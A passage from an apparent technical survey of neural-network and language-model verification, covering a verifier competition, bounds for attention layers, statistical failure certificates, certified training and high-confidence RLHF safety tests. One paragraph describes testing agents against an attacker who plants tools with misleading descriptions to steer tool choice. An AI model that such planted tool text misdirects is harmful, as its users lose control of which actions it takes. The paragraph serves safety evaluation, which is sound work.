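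A huge network can therefore be easy to verify on a tiny region. Some of the VGG16 problems change a single pixel. Another 100 problems test whether a classifier of indoor scenes, with up to 7.4 million parameters, gives the same answer when the camera moves by amounts like a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them. The drone controller is tiny, but each property has to hold over a range of flight states, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties in that group.

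Networks with few inputs are easier to verify because the verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. The type of activation also matters. The traffic-sign networks round their values to −1 or 1, and no tool proved any property of them. α,β-CROWN settled 36 problems on these networks, all by finding counterexamples.

A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by adding uncertain ReLUs without changing the function it computes. For example, ReLU(x1 + 3) is always on when x1 is between −1 and 1. Replacing it with 3 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) gives the same output but adds two uncertain ReLUs. The top two tools still settled all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter group, while PyRAT settled 94.

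The sentence classifiers are small networks that read embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model, Sentence-BERT, produces from sentences. The verifier analyses only the classifier, not Sentence-BERT. The input region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of one sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may have an embedding outside it. A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence produces, so it is hard to say what the 662 counterexamples in this group mean for users.

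### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Vibecheck, which came second, is mostly the work of an AI coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344, and the organisers found no wrong answers. Stony Brook's older verifier, nnenum, scored 489, though it ran without a graphics processor.

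This does not show that a novice could have done the same. Bak has developed verifiers for years, helps organise the competition and proposed several of its benchmarks. Most of Vibecheck's methods were already published, although its developers think its branch-and-bound solver may be new.

The early evidence on Vibecheck's reliability is reassuring, although people did not write its code line by line, which might make hidden bugs more likely. On the problems with planted counterexamples, it found 39 counterexamples and reported 14 proofs, the same number of proofs as α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA. It has been in only one competition, so bugs may not have surfaced yet.

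### What makes transformers hard to verify

Large language models are transformers, and these contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each by a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token gives a score s_j to every token j that it can draw on. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

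w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)),

and the layer outputs the weighted average of values computed from the K tokens.

Each score comes from multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. A verifier that bounds the lists separately ignores how they vary together. For example, if both numbers in a product equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, the product is x² and never negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −1.

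Softmax causes a similar loss when a verifier bounds each weight separately and ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. If two tokens both have the value 1, their weighted average is exactly 1. But if the verifier uses only the bounds of 0.4 to 0.6 on each weight, it gets a range of 0.8 to 1.2, and the next layer starts from that looser range.

Many verifiers represent sets of values as zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments to a central point. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, explain that these are fast but cannot describe softmax's effect precisely. A richer kind of zonotope can, but existing versions need a solver whose running time can grow exponentially. They propose replacing the solver with Lagrangian duality, an optimisation technique.

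Transformers also usually rescale each token's values by dividing by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation can come close to zero in the region, a small change in the input can have a large effect. The competition's vision transformers avoid this problem by dividing by constants fixed during training. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties that allowed each pixel value to change by one brightness level out of 255.

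ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, but this result needs independent checking. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that returned "true" for every property would probably have received a perfect score. On a set of ordinary image classifiers, ACT settled 49 of 200 problems and α,β-CROWN settled 160.

Text adds a difficulty because words, unlike pixel brightness, cannot change by small amounts. A proof about a region around one word's embedding covers another word only if the region contains that word's embedding. Checking every text is infeasible. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model would have to try all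 of them in the worst case.

### Proofs about attention

One step of the calculation now has an exact solution. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, assume that the verifier knows a lower and an upper limit for each score and wants the smallest possible value of c_1·w_1 + … + c_K·w_K. Writing y_j for e^(s_j), this is

(c_1·y_1 + … + c_K·y_K) / (y_1 + … + y_K).

If all but one of the scores y_j stay fixed, the fraction only rises or only falls as the remaining one grows. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one of its two limits. Of these 2ᴷ combinations, the one that gives the minimum always has the scores for the smallest coefficients at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, so the verifier only has to sort the coefficients and check K + 1 candidates. With coefficients 0, 1 and 2 and every y_j between 1 and 3, the four candidates give 1,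 0.6, 0.71 and 1, so the minimum is 0.6.

On small models, the new method can certify many more images than CROWN. For networks that tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, CROWN certified 20% of the correctly classified images and the new method 78%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 3% to 13%. For networks that pass the attention output through further layers, the certified share of all test images of clothing rose from 5.6% to 14%.

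No verifier that uses only the separate limits on the scores can do better than the exact solution. But this solution ignores how the scores in a real network depend on each other, and further progress requires tracking those dependencies.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied their method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They let every number in the tokens' embeddings change by up to 0.002 and asked whether the model's most likely next token could change. They certified that the original top token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary in 20 of 50. Each certificate took about 18 seconds.

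Changes this small are at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the given input and adds an allowance for the error. For GPT-2, the allowance is estimated from sampled points and then doubled. Zhang and colleagues call their results sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, but the certificates are not quite proofs because the doubled estimate can still be too low.

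An error allowance can also be derived without sampling. On a small four-layer transformer, this allowance was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one, so a verification method that used it would be rigorous but would probably certify far fewer cases.

Their results for GPT-2's first attention layer need no sampling. With changes of up to 0.001, they proved in 70% of cases that the token with the largest weight stays the same. An attack search showed that the true share was at most 73%, so the bounds are nearly as good as possible. In the second layer, the certified share fell to 48%, while the attack search gave an upper limit of 78%. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, second-layer certificates took about 45 minutes each.

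Such proofs can test claims about how a model works. Earlier researchers had identified two parts of GPT-2's first layer, called attention heads, that detect repeated words. With changes of up to 0.0005, one head provably kept its attention on the repeated word in all 60 test prompts, and the other in only one. Even without changes, the second head picked out the repeated word in only 36 of the prompts.

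The developers of NeuralSAT are also working on GPT models, with a set representation called ZonoGPT.

### Replacing the transformer with a simpler machine

Another strategy is to translate the transformer into something that existing tools can analyse. Agarwal and colleagues use weighted automata, which are finite-state machines with a number attached to each transition. The automaton scores a text by multiplying the numbers along each path the text can take and adding up the products.

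Running totals can compute the attention output at a single position, one token at a time. A standard learning method then fits an automaton to the outputs, using a table with a row and a column for every text up to some length. The theorem bounds the automaton's error in terms of how closely a simpler table approximates this one.

The table grows exponentially with the maximum length, and with GPT-2's vocabulary it already needs more than 10¹⁴ rows for three tokens. The theory covers only one-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tested it on a real transformer. They suggest that the exponential growth reflects a basic conflict between what transformers can express and what automata can handle efficiently. At present, the work connects transformers to automata theory but does not provide a way to verify language models.

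### Spreading a proof over several processors

Large models also strain the memory of a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin borrowed two techniques that developers use to train such models on many processors. In one test, they used a network with one hidden layer and about 1.1 billion weights. Dividing its weights and bound calculations between two processors reduced the memory needed per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The test shows that bounds can be computed for a network of that size, but not that they would be tight enough to prove anything useful about a deep network.

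The other technique stores half of each weight matrix on each processor and assembles the full matrix just before using it. The computed limits are identical to the last bit, and peak memory falls by 34 to 39% on wide networks. With this method, branch and bound completed a proof for an image classifier from an earlier competition.

But branch and bound gains less from dividing the weights among processors, because most of its memory holds the slopes that α-CROWN adjusts, one for every uncertain ReLU. All the cases in a batch can use the same weights, but each case has its own slopes. More processors will help only if the slopes can be divided among them too.

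### Statistical certificates for language models

Random testing avoids all these obstacles because the tester only has to run the model. For a language model, the tester also needs a distribution of prompts and a judge that decides whether each reply is a failure.

Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues have developed such certificates for several kinds of failure. For bias, they sample sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, with random text in front, and a detector checks whether the model treats the groups differently. For knowledge, they build questions from random paths through a database of linked facts, so a correct answer must combine several facts. For dangerous conversations, they sample sequences of related questions, and a judge checks whether the model gives a catastrophic answer. Each certificate is a Clopper–Pearson interval for the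 probability of failure under the distribution they sampled from.

A small sample can reveal a high failure rate but can't establish a low one. If 25 of 50 sampled prompts cause a failure, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 36% to 64%, so even its lower end is high. If none of the 50 does, the interval still extends to 7.1%. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 replies without a failure, and the judge has to assess all of them.

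The judge's mistakes enter the guarantee directly. Let f be the true failure probability. Suppose the judge misses a share b of the real failures and wrongly flags a share a of the harmless replies. The rate at which it reports failures is then

r = f·(1 − b) + (1 − f)·a.

Random testing limits r, not f. Since the last term cannot be negative, f is at most r/(1 − b). If the tester certifies that r is at most 0.1% and the judge misses one failure in five (b = 0.2), f is at most 0.125%.

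The tester also has to measure b. Suppose people collect 100 real failures and the judge misses five. With 95% confidence, b is at most 10.2%, which raises the limit on f from 0.1% to 0.111%. The chances of error in r and b add up, so a certificate with 99% confidence in r has only 94% confidence in f. The correction also assumes that the 100 failures resemble those the model would produce in the test. If the judge never recognises harmful advice in some language, and none of the 100 examples is in that language, the correction will be too small.

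False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a judge flags 1% of harmless replies, the measured failure rate will be about 1% even for a perfect model. To certify a much lower rate, people have to review the flagged replies. Without a measured b, the certificate can only cover how often this judge flags this model.

One can also calculate the probability of a bad reply without sampling any replies. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built a tool called LLMChecker that builds a tree of possible replies to one prompt at a time. At each step, it keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%, or until it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It groups all other tokens into a single branch that it does not follow. A program called a model checker then calculates the exact probability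 that a reply in the tree is, for example, biased according to an automatic measure. They applied the tool to versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, among others.

The calculation is exact for the replies in the tree but does not cover any others. If the tree keeps 90% of the probability at each step, it contains only about 35% of the probability after ten tokens. The true chance of a bad reply could then be up to about 65 percentage points higher than the calculated value. Keeping more tokens narrows this gap, but even three per step gives 59,049 ten-token replies. Rare harmful replies are also likely to fall in the branches that the tool leaves out.

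### From single replies to agents

An agent takes many actions in a row, so a certificate for single replies does not cover a whole run. If each action had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a run of 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance of including at least one mistake. But the actions are not independent, since an early mistake changes what the agent sees next.

An agent's whole run can be treated as one sample. Chaudhary, Singh and a colleague do this to test how agents choose tools. In each run, an attacker adds tools with misleading descriptions and revises them according to the agent's choices. Repeating the run gives a lower bound on how often the agent picks the right tool. The bound applies only to that attacker, and a stronger one could make the agent pick the wrong tool more often.

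Runs must also be independent. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, or changes a website that later runs use, the tester has to reset everything before each run. Certifying a failure probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence requires 460 runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, they take a little over three days, or a few hours on 20 copies of the test environment.

### Comparing the approaches

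Few comparisons between approaches use the same network and the same property. Every tool in the competition gets the same problems, but the guarantees can still differ. NNV and its successor n2v can fall back on conformal inference for large networks, and results obtained this way earn the same points as proofs.

In most other comparisons, each method is applied to a different property, as when Baluta and colleagues compared random testing with ERAN and Hashemi and colleagues compared conformal inference with smoothing. Zhang and colleagues could run α-CROWN on a small language model only after changing its activation function. The table below therefore shows what each approach has been used for and does not rank them.

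| Approach | A large model it has reached | Property | Guarantee | Cost per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive proof | VGG16, 138 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | Every input in the region | Up to about 20 minutes |
| Exhaustive proof for transformers | Vision transformer, 76,000 parameters | Same label after changes of one brightness level | Every input in the region | Up to 100 seconds |
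| Linear approximation with a sampled error allowance | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Same next token after tiny embedding changes | Every input in the region, if the allowance is large enough | About 18 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | ImageNet classifier with a diffusion model in front | Same label within a Euclidean distance | Every input in the region, with confidence 1 − δ, for the smoothed classifier | Seconds to an hour |
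| Proved bounds on failure probability | ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Safe advice under a stated input distribution | Upper and lower limits, with no sampling error | 47 seconds to 6.5 minutes |
| Tree of likely replies | Versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral | No bad reply to one prompt | Exact probability within the tree | Grows exponentially with reply length |
| Random testing | Any model that a tester can query | No failure that the judge recognises | Failure probability at most p, with confidence 1 − δ | About 460 clean replies for p = 1% at 99% confidence |
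| Mechanistic estimation | Random networks, 256 units per layer | Average output or probability of a rare output | None for an individual network | About as much computation as 5,700 runs |

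## Training networks so that proofs succeed

The approaches compared so far take the network as given. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, which researchers call certified training. This can increase the share of test images on which a verifier can certify the network from almost none to most.

### Robust networks that verifiers cannot certify

The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training, which attacks the network at each training step, typically with PGD, and then trains it on the altered images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. An attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, or two brightness levels. The network classified 88% of test images correctly when they were unaltered and 73% under a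 strong set of attacks. But a branch-and-bound verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

A second network had the same architecture but was trained with certified training. Of the same 500 images, it classified 71% correctly under attack, and the verifier certified 64%. The first network was about as hard to attack but harder to verify.

Adversarial training does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight. It may produce large weights whose effects nearly cancel on real inputs, but interval propagation can't account for the cancellation and adds up their worst-case effects. Loose bounds in one layer leave more ReLUs in the next that could be either active or inactive, and branch and bound may have to split on each of them.

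A small change to the two-input network shows how weights affect this. Replace the weight on x2 with an adjustable number a:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + a·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − a·x2)
- y = h1 + h2

For any a between 0 and 1, the largest value of y on the square is 2. Interval propagation, the simplest verifier, gives an upper limit of 2 + 2a, which is 4 for the original network. Lowering a to 0.25 reduces this limit to 2.5, so interval propagation can prove "y is at most 2.5" without any splitting. Lowering a also leaves fewer ReLUs uncertain. In the box that reaches 0.15 in each direction from (0.2, 0), both ReLUs are uncertain when a is 1 and always on when a is 0.25.

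The drawback is that the new network's output hardly depends on x2. At (0, 1) the original network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 0.25, which makes the new network less useful if the task depends on x2. Certified training also gives up some sensitivity to inputs to make proofs easier, but it does so across millions of weights.

### Interval bounds as a loss

A classifier gives every class a score and returns the class with the highest one. Let z_i be the correct class's lead over wrong class i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

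L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−z_i)),

which shrinks as the leads grow. Interval training uses the worst leads that the verifier cannot rule out:

1. Take a training image and the box of all images within ε of it.
2. Use interval propagation to compute a lower limit on each lead over the whole box.
3. Put these lower limits into the formula in place of the leads. Call the result L_ver.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce L_ver.

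The true worst-case loss in the box cannot exceed L_ver. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.05. If the interval lower limit on that lead is −1, L_ver is 1.31. When L_ver is below ln 2, or about 0.69, every lower limit on the correct class's lead is positive, which proves the network robust at that training image.

Training on the full box from the start works poorly because the interval limits of an untrained deep network are enormous. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2019, raised ε from 0 to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. Over the same period, they shifted gradually from the ordinary loss to the interval loss by minimising κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver and lowering κ from 1 to 0. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes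 later refinements, such as smaller initial weights, that keep the limits from exploding and shorten the schedule. It also reports that spending longer on the ordinary loss than earlier researchers had allowed often gives better results.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Interval limits exaggerate what an attacker can do, so training on them alone sacrifices a lot of accuracy. An attack gives the opposite error, because it may miss the worst point in the box. If L_adv is the loss at the point that the attack finds, the true worst-case loss lies between L_adv and L_ver. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises a weighted average of the two:

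α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv.

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives interval training. In the two-class example, suppose an attack cuts the lead from 3 to 1. Then L_adv is 0.31, and the mixed loss with α = 0.5 is 0.81.

Two related methods reach the middle ground differently. CC-IBP averages the leads instead of the losses. For example, averaging leads of 1 and −1 gives a lead of 0, and so a loss of 0.69. SABR applies interval propagation only to a small box around the point the attack found.

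A low mixed loss does not prove that a network is robust, because the true worst-case loss can be higher. Networks trained with a mixed loss also tend to need a stronger verifier than interval propagation. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published MTL-IBP network for changes of 2/255, CROWN alone certified 50% of test images, compared with the published 63% for the same settings with branch and bound.

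Researchers have recently improved the mixture by adding a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network, called the student, learns to imitate. De Palma trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images labelled correctly) from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%.

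Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace L_adv with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. They suggest that this gives training a gentler target. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit moves further above the others, but a student matches a teacher that assigns 80% to one class and 10% to another when its logits for those classes differ by only ln 8, about 2.1. In their comparison at 2/255, their method certified 65.2% of images and De Palma's 59.8%, although De Palma's had higher standard accuracy. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, and De Palma's own networks did certify more than 59.8%.

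### Why looser bounds often train better

Training on bounds from interval propagation, the loosest method in common use, has usually produced better networks than training on tighter linear relaxations. This is surprising because tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case and would seem to make a better loss.

One explanation, which Melis and colleagues attribute to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN, for example, usually gives the lower line of a ReLU a slope of 1 if u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise. In the two-input network u and −l are equal, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slopes and move the lower limit on y from 0 to −2. Training takes small steps in the direction that seems to reduce the loss, and jumps like this make that direction unreliable.

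Mao and colleagues point instead to the effect on the network, finding that interval training produces networks whose interval limits are close to the true ones, while training on other relaxations does not. The adjustable weight a suggests why. The upper limit on y is 2 + 2a with intervals and 2 + a with linear relaxation, while the true maximum is always 2. A loss based on the interval limit therefore pushes a down twice as hard as one based on linear relaxation. A loss based on the true maximum would not push a down at all, so the network would stay just as hard to bound.

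CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final output, is an exception to this pattern. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned it carefully, it certified up to 60.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for plain intervals. But at 8/255, it reached its best certified accuracy only when training phased out the CROWN part almost completely. So looser relaxations may help mainly when the boxes are large. Other researchers are trying to smooth the loss so that tighter relaxations become practical for training.

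### The best certified networks of 2026

Ladner and colleagues report separate results for the six image classifiers from the 2026 competition on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per problem. All six have seven layers and were trained with MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Each row covers 10,000 test images.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
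|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Other work from 2026 beats some of these figures. Kaulen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 30.67% on TinyImageNet, with a standard accuracy of 39.75%. Melis and colleagues certified 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but their lead of 0.35 points is too small to mean much. Kaulen and colleagues ignore differences of up to half a point because retraining the same network can change the result by that much. Neither group matched the 66.04% at 2/255.

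Progress at the larger radius has almost stopped. With better tuning, the plain interval method from 2019 certified 35.35%, about as much as the newest methods, though its standard accuracy was lower. Training for certification also reduces standard accuracy most at this radius. De Palma's adversarially trained network for 8/255 had a standard accuracy of 78%, over 20 points above the certified networks in the table. Larger images remain difficult too. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified 14% of images at 1/255, with a standard accuracy of 29%.

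Published certified accuracies also tend to be too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Each proof is still valid for its image, but the figure overstates how well the network would do on new images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, the results were nearly always worse.

### When proofs run out of time

About 5% of the proof attempts on the six competition networks timed out, and Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification is becoming "a major computational bottleneck". The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 support this conclusion. Depending on how many of the undecided images are robust, the true robust accuracy could be between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the network of normal width. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more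 robust.

At 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the best certified accuracy in the table by at most 1.34 points, to 36.83%. Larger gains require better networks, because most of the uncertified images are either misclassified or have a known counterexample.

Making progress by giving verifiers more time takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and still identified the same best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. For SABR's networks at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,585 hours to 227. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that take little computation to verify. Such networks would also help developers, who have to repeat the proofs whenever they change the weights.

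### Training controllers with a verifier in the loop

A neural network that controls a drone or robot must satisfy a property over a whole region of states, not just near one input. Researchers often train a second network to help prove that it does.

For stability, the second network computes a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller lowers V at every step, the system settles at the target. The verifier must prove that the controller lowers V from every state in the region. In the simplest training loop, the verifier searches for states where V does not fall, the program trains both networks on those states, and the cycle repeats.

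CT-BaB goes further by training on the verifier's bounds and splitting the regions where those bounds are too loose. It produced the drone controller in the 2026 competition, where each property covers a ring of states between two values of V. Ladner and colleagues report counterexamples to 12 of the 80 properties, so some were false despite this training. The proofs apply to a simulated drone, in which a small network replaces the laws of motion.

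Another group of competition problems, cersyve, concerns safety certificates, which are networks that mark out a set of states that satisfy the safety limits and that the controller never leaves. The developers supplied two networks for each control task, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning, and their full toolkit includes training guided by a verifier. The three best tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. One would expect this even split if fine-tuning had repaired every certificate, but the totals do not show which networks passed.

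Faster verifiers make such loops more practical. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team claims that a new technique more than halves the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions. The technique discards parts of the region that the verifier has already shown to be safe.

### Which guarantees survive without a final check

Certified training makes a proof more likely to succeed, but the guarantee still comes from a check after training. Computing the interval loss also produces proofs, but they apply only to the training images and the weights before the next update. The trained network therefore needs a new proof for each image.

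A property is guaranteed without such a check only if the architecture enforces it. For example, if the two-input network returns the smaller of y and 1.5, its output is at most 1.5 whatever the weights are. This changes the output on about 14% of the square, which may not be acceptable.

For robustness, the usual constraint limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Suppose the constant is 1 and distance means the largest change to any pixel. A change of ε then moves each score by at most ε. An attacker can lower the top score and raise another by at most ε each, so the network's answer cannot change if the top score leads by more than 2ε. Checking the lead takes one run of the network.

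One way to enforce the limit is to rescale the weights entering each unit so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. In the two-input network they add up to 2 in both layers, so halving every weight meets the condition and changes the output from y to y/4. But y/4 never changes by more than half the change in the input, so the network uses only half of the steepness that the limit allows. This can make it harder for the network to separate the classes.

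SortNet is the best-known network of this type for pixel-by-pixel changes. In the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, it was still well ahead at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. But SortNet certified only 56.94% at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet, far behind the best ReLU networks. Its architecture limits how fast the scores can change, but cannot ensure that the correct class leads by enough for a proof.

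A check can also cover weights that training has not reached yet. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) gives the weights ranges and uses interval propagation to bound the loss or accuracy for all weights in those ranges. In the two-input example, the upper limit of 2 + 2a proves that y is at most 2.5 for every a between 0 and 0.25. A developer can therefore continue training without a new proof as long as a stays in that range.

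## Training with high-probability guarantees

The bounds for random testing can't certify a trained network from its results on its own training data, because they assume that the developer fixed the network before drawing the samples. Training adjusts the network to do well on those samples, so good results on them are weak evidence about new inputs.

The gap between robustness on training images and on test images can be large. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness training, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked an adversarially trained image classifier. It withstood the attack on about 74% of its training images but only 49% of test images.

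Suppose a developer tests networks on n = 10,000 random inputs and wants 99% confidence, so δ = 0.01. If one network, fixed in advance, handles every input correctly, the developer can certify with that confidence that its failure probability is at most ln(1/δ)/n ≈ 0.00046. Suppose instead that the developer has 1,000 candidate networks, each with a true failure probability slightly above this bound. Each has about a 1% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so on average about ten pass, and a certificate for any of these would be false.

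Dividing δ by the number of candidates corrects for the choice. The limit becomes

ln(1,000/δ)/n = 0.00115,

which is two and a half times as high but still useful. However, training usually chooses from far more than 1,000 networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and at 32 bits each they can take 2^416,000 combinations of values. For that many candidates the formula gives a limit of 29, which is useless for a probability.

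The simplest remedy is to keep some of the inputs out of training. If the network passes 5,000 held-out inputs without a failure, the limit is 0.00092, however many candidates the developer considered beforehand. This is lower than the corrected limit for 1,000 candidates, but the network trains on only half the data.

### Algorithms that may return no solution

Seldonian algorithms make the held-out test part of the training procedure. Philip Thomas and colleagues described the framework in a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), and published it in a journal in 2019. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states a requirement directly, such as "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%", instead of tuning a penalty until the model seems safe enough. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

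1. Split the data into a training part and a safety part.
2. Use the training part to choose one candidate model.
3. Use the safety part to compute an upper limit, at confidence 1 − δ, on how badly the candidate violates the requirement.
4. If the limit shows that the candidate meets the requirement, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The probability that this procedure returns a model that violates the requirement is at most δ. This does not mean that a returned model is safe with probability 1 − δ. If training always produces unsafe candidates and δ is 0.01, the procedure returns a model at most 1% of the time, but every model it returns is unsafe. Returning nothing counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the guarantee, just as a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound.

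The guarantee covers one run, so a developer who gets "No Solution Found" and tests another candidate on the same safety data has to divide δ among the attempts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

### Human feedback with a safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) applied the framework to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added a cost model that learns which answers people consider more harmful, and trained the language model to keep the average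 cost below a threshold.

The new method, HC-RLHF, adds a held-out test of that average. From m held-out prompts it computes

upper limit = average cost + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If s is 5, m is 4,000 and δ is 0.1, the second term is about 0.1, so the measured average has to be at least 0.1 below the threshold. During training, the method uses a larger margin than the test requires, because a candidate tends to look safer on the data that shaped it.

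Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On the smallest, they ran the whole procedure 30 times with δ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, the zero-failure bound would support a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence, just enough to match δ = 0.1. But the trials used resampled versions of the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

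In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 72,000 samples and reserved 4,000 for the safety test. They tried five thresholds from 0 down to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Despite HC-RLHF's extra caution, GPT-4 judged its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 new prompts and less helpful on 30. It judged them more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

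The guarantee limits only the average cost, so a model can count as "safe" while giving a few terrible answers if enough of the others are mild. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a threshold of 0. The costs come from a learned model, and the loss used to train it depends only on the difference in cost between two answers. Adding 5 to every cost would leave that loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't make 0 the boundary between harmless and harmful. Safe RLHF had extra loss terms that pushed the costs of harmful and harmless answers apart, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out.

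They do state two other assumptions. The t-test requires the sample average to be normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples, and the prompts in use must come from the same distribution as those in the test. They suggest replacing the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality when the costs are bounded.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) fine-tunes a language model for a new task while limiting the share of safety examples on which the model gets noticeably worse, rather than the average degradation. The degradation Δ on each example is how much the loss on a safe answer has risen since fine-tuning began. At most 5% of examples may have Δ above 0.1.

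Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so the method replaces each count with max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), which is never smaller than the count. With the threshold τ at 0.1 and β at 10, this simplifies to max(10Δ, 0). In practice, the method therefore still limits an average, but improvements count as zero, so they can't offset the examples that got worse.

In a severe test, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 35% of 700 held-out harmful prompts before fine-tuning on a film-review task, 55% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 34% with the constraint. The constraint reduced accuracy more on school maths problems, where it reached 27% instead of 63%. The method has no safety test and checks its limit only on small batches of training examples, so it does not certify anything. But a developer could use it in step 2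 of a Seldonian algorithm to choose a better candidate.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

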